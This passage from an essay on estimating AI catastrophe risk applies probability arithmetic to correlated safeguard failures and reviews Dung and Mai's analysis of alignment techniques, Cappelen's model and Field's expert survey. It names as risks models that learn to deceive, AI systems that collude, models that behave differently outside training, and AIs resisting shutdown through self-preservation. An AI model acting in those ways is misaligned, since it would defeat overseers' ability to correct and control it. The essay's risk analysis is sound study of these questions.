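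Now suppose that a fast race could cause all three objections to fail. In such a race, developers cut their precautions, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and governments hesitate to slow their own companies. Suppose also that the probability of a fast race is 0.5, and that the objections' chances of failure are 0.7, 0.95 and 0.95 if it happens and 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 if it doesn't.

| | Harmless motives fail | Friendly AI fails | Regulation fails | All three fail |
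|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast race | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.632 |
| No fast race | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.020 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.326 |

Each protection is as reliable on average as before, but the chance that all of them fail has risen by two-thirds, from 0.196 to 0.326. About 97% of the danger now comes from the fast race. If the law worked perfectly without a race but no better than before during one, the chance that all the protections fail would drop only to 0.316. Halving the chance of a fast race would lower it to 0.173.

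Cappelen and colleagues' method can handle this, because they estimate each protection's chance of failure on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. Anyone who learns that AI systems have dangerous motives should suspect a fast race, which raises the friendly AI's chance of failure from 0.7 to 0.89. If the friendly AI fails too, regulation's chance of failure is 0.92, so the chance that all three fail is 0.4 × 0.89 × 0.92, again about 0.33. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on an earlier version of their paper, Grossi (2025) likewise argues that the relationships between the protections make doom more probable than it first appears to someone with no reason to favour any outcome.

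One protection may also not be enough. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) leaves open which combination of measures would make an AI's goals safe, and considers that developers might need all of them. The objections could also depend on each other. Suppose regulation only buys time, and a friendly AI can arrive first only if it has that time. Both must then work for either to protect us, and the probability of that is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Even with no common cause, the chance of catastrophe is 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.364.

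### Do safeguards fail independently?

The motive objection and the friendly-AI objection both depend on developers' methods for giving models good goals. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine whether those methods would fail under the same conditions. In their example, a single technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

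Dung and Mai check seven safety techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capability, a model that learns to deceive early in training, and AI systems that collude. Three of the techniques are cheap and easy to add to current training. In the first, people score a model's answers; in the second, another AI scores them using written principles; and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that five of the seven conditions could make all three fail.

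The techniques with different weaknesses tend to be less practical. One example is Scientist AI, a system proposed by Bengio and others that would explain and predict but not act. It avoids several of the shared weaknesses, but it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models, so companies that fear falling behind are unlikely to choose it. A more practical combination is to have two AIs debate before a human judge and to adjust the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty. At least one of these two techniques withstands every condition except dangerous generalisation, where a model behaves well in training and differently elsewhere. That condition threatens six of the seven techniques.

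Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory. They assess whether a condition could make a technique fail, not how often it would, and they leave out monitoring and other safeguards that might catch a badly trained model. Their results therefore can't supply a number for the calculation, but they give a good reason to doubt that failures would be independent. If a company trains its protector the same way as its other models, one unnoticed flaw could spoil both.

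Shared flaws also weaken the hope that many AIs would balance each other. Cappelen and colleagues describe a simple model in which having many superintelligences is safer than having one. Suppose each has a 30% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 30% chance of survival. If there are many, about 30% of them will be aligned, and if the AIs bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones can secure roughly 30% of the world's resources and humanity survives. Cappelen and colleagues add that the AIs might fight, that the misaligned ones might easily destroy us anyway, and that aligning an AI might make it weaker. The model also assumes that whether one AI is aligned is independent of whether the others are. If they all learn in the same way, there may be a 30% chance that nearly all are aligned and a 70% chance that hardly any are, which puts our chance of survival back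 near 30%.

### How one protection affects another

Regulation can help alignment even when it fails to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Dung and Mai think political action is central to getting developers to accept the drawbacks of safer methods. They think governments could also help by influencing how AI develops, since sudden jumps in capability threaten most alignment techniques. In the independent version of the example, suppose a law only delays superintelligence by a few years, but the delay lowers the friendly AI's chance of failure from 0.7 to 0.5. The total risk then falls from 0.196 to 0.14.

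Confidence in one protection can also weaken another. Engineers and policymakers already tend to assume that the other group is dealing with the problem. If lawmakers relaxed because they expected a friendly AI, and regulation's chance of failure rose from 0.7 to 0.9, the combined chance of failure would rise to 0.252. An objection can therefore become less true when people use it as a reason to do nothing.

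Cappelen and colleagues describe a more awkward conflict, in which preventing accidents can make a ban on AI research less likely. They imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the technology and destroys humanity. Suppose better safety work lowers the chance of dangerous motives from 0.4 to 0.3, but the lack of accidents raises regulation's chance of failure to 0.9. The total risk is then 0.189, only slightly lower than the original 0.196.

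They do not conclude that anyone should cause accidents, or that safety work is useless. Preventing an accident protects the people it would have harmed, and a small accident might not have led to a ban anyway. They recommend that people who want a ban prepare to argue for one when an accident or a near miss occurs. The Hugging Face breach produced no binding limit on frontier models, which shows how hard it could be to win a ban this way.

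### What AI experts believe

If we can't calculate the risk, we might ask people who know the technology. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Their opinions fell into two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. People in the second see AI as an agent that may escape control and expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

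Many of these experts, but not a majority, accept the motive objection. About 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while 51% expected self-preservation to emerge. Although 43% thought people overstate catastrophic risks, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them.

Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, were also less likely to agree that we can always turn AI off (15%, compared with 41% of the rest). Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments more than from disagreement with them.

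His evidence for this is weak. The 15% is only three or four people. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that people overstate the risk, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about it. Field gave respondents a short passage to read, in some cases a warning by Russell, and found no clear effect on their opinions. Longer reading might have done more, but if sceptics had simply never met the argument, one would expect the passage to have had a clearer effect.

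The sample is a problem too. Field emailed 1,090 people, and only about one in ten replied. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme, which also funded the study. He didn't ask whether a friendly AI would come first or whether governments would act in time, so his survey covers little more than one of the three objections.

The two clusters show that an expert's beliefs come in groups, which affects the calculation. Suppose half the experts give the fast-race numbers in the example and half give the others, and we think the two camps are equally likely to be right. Averaging their answers on each protection and then multiplying gives 0.196, while multiplying each expert's answers and then averaging gives 0.326. A survey that reports only the average answer to each question would therefore hide much of the risk the experts see.

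Experts' overall estimates range even more widely. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and LeCun, who puts it below 1%. In 2026, Hubinger and Hinton both gave figures of 10% or more. For the largest survey, Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, before the agents and break-ins of 2026. According to Field, roughly 40% of respondents in AI Impacts' research gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10% chance.

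The wording of the question made a large difference in that survey. When Grace and colleagues asked about AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 5%. When they asked other respondents about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The second possibility is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely, which means these medians are not precise measurements of the risk.

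Expertise in building AI also doesn't make someone an expert on treaties or elections, which matter just as much to the result. Two people can give different numbers without disagreeing if one estimates the risk within a decade and the other the risk over centuries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the modelling of frontier AI risks as "nascent" compared with practice in other safety-critical industries. Cappelen and colleagues note that their estimates fit well with surveys of people in the field, but this is modest support because both rest on the same kind of judgement.

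Governments and companies still have to decide what to do without large statistical trials. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares their position with NASA's before the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger. The engineers who warned against launching had no such trials either, but going ahead also required a judgement about the risk. For most people, a 20% chance of catastrophe would justify the same precautions as a 33% chance. A one in ten thousand chance might not, but three equally reliable, independent protections would each have to work more than 95% of the time to reduce the risk that far.
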